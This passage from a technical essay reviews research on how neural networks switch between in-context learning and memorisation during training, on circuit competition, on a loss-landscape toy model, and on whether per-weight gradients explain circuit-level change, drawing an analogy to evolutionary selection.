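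In-context learning appeared first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the memory-based one took over. To locate the change, the researchers exchanged layers between saved versions of the model. At any point after in-context learning appeared, replacing the second layer with its final version made almost no difference. Putting an earlier version's first layer into later versions kept the earlier behaviour. So both strategies used the second layer to copy a label to the output, and the first layer determined which label it copied.

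They then trained models on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where memory was useless. Models trained from scratch made little progress for a long time. When the researchers supplied a fixed second layer from a model that had ended training using the memory-based strategy, in-context learning developed quickly. In a stricter test, the second layer came from models trained only on data that in-context learning could not solve. This layer helped only if those models had seen between about 10 million and 32 million sequences.

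Singh and colleagues reproduced the pattern with four vectors, a, b, c and d, trained by gradient descent on the loss

(|a\*b\*c\* − abc|² + μ) × |d\*b\*c\* − dbc|² + α|ad|²

The starred vectors are targets, and each product contains every combination of the vectors' entries. Both strategies need b and c, but in-context learning also needs a, and the memory-based strategy also needs d. The α term penalises having both a and d, and μ makes the memory-based strategy better in the long run. With 20 entries in a and 160 in d, a forms first and later returns to zero as d replaces it. The slopes for b and c include credit from both strategies, so b and c can form through either strategy, and the other can then use them.

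When μ is zero, the faster strategy permanently dominates. This suggested that in-context learning would last if the data made it as accurate as memory. It did persist when the matching character in each sequence was identical to the one to be labelled, instead of another drawing of the same character. With this change, it also showed no decline in a 12-layer model, although the ordinary 12-layer run still had some in-context learning at the end of the experiment.

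### Rise and fall without competing circuits

An ability can appear and then fade even when there are no circuits to compete. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied models whose internal features stay fixed, so training only adjusts how much each feature contributes. Each input contained several examples of a linear relationship, and the model had to predict the next value. The models were trained on a limited set of relationships and tested on new ones.

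The fixed-feature networks did poorly on new relationships at first, improved after roughly 100,000 to a million inputs, and got worse after about 10 million. Turnbull and Simon showed that the best solution for the training set is a sum of simple and complicated terms. The simple terms give a general method that works on new relationships, and the complicated ones encode the particular relationships in the training set. The model learns the simple terms first, so it generalises for a while before it finishes memorising.

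A two-term example shows that this requires no interaction. Suppose both terms have a training target of 1, and the first approaches it at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 0.01. Each moves steadily toward its target, unaffected by the other. If new relationships need the first term to be 1 and the second to be 0, the squared error on them starts at 1, drops to about 0.002 at time 5, and climbs to 0.40 by time 100. This independence requires both fixed features and a squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, learning one feature can hold back the learning of another even when the kernel is fixed.

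Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers, which do change their features. All the models saw 256 relationships, but the researchers varied the set's kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies in its tails. Models trained on sets with a normal amount of kurtosis eventually memorised the relationships, those trained with 30% of that amount took longer, and those trained with none continued to generalise throughout training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise found that the ability to generalise faded in models that had never formed the copying circuits that others think produce it.

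These findings are consistent with the layer exchanges by Singh and colleagues, which show directly that two strategies shared a layer in their model. But the findings show that an ability's rise and fall is weak evidence for competing circuits unless someone also intervenes on the circuits.

### The next step and the finished network

For one small step, the slopes for individual weights fully account for the change in a network. A circuit strengthens at the rate ∇x·∇U, which is a sum over weights, so there is no extra force on the circuit beyond those on its weights. None of the experiments on starvation, grokking or shared layers suggests otherwise. Weight decay also acts on each weight separately.

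Over a long run, the slopes keep changing, and recalculating them at every step amounts to training the network again. That would reproduce the result without letting us predict what would alter it. Researchers did use the circuit accounts to predict that removing training examples could make a network ungrok, and that repeating an identical character could preserve in-context learning. Such predictions are the best reason to use units larger than a weight, and they partly answer the complaint that averages leave out the causes that matter.

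The larger units are less clearly defined than weights, however. In *Gradient Starvation*, a feature is a direction in a matrix computed at the start of training. Varma and colleagues isolated memorising circuits by training separate networks on random labels, and generalising circuits by looking for a known algorithm. Singh and colleagues treated a layer as a unit and confirmed its role by exchanging it. The exchanges are the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed the proposed unit and observed the effect on behaviour.

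Knowing the goal that training rewards is also not enough to predict a circuit. In both coloured-digit networks, reading colour lowered the training loss but was the wrong method for the test. Sourbut, who wrote the LessWrong equivalence proof, mentions that people often draw a broader conclusion from the comparison with evolution, which is that selecting systems that achieve a goal need not produce systems that want it.

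Selection acts on whole networks only when engineers train several and keep one. Varma and colleagues found that networks trained on datasets of the same size could differ in how efficient their circuits were, depending on their random starting weights. Someone who kept the network with the best accuracy on new examples would be selecting a whole combination of weights, including the interactions among them, just as selection among asexual clones acts on whole genotypes.
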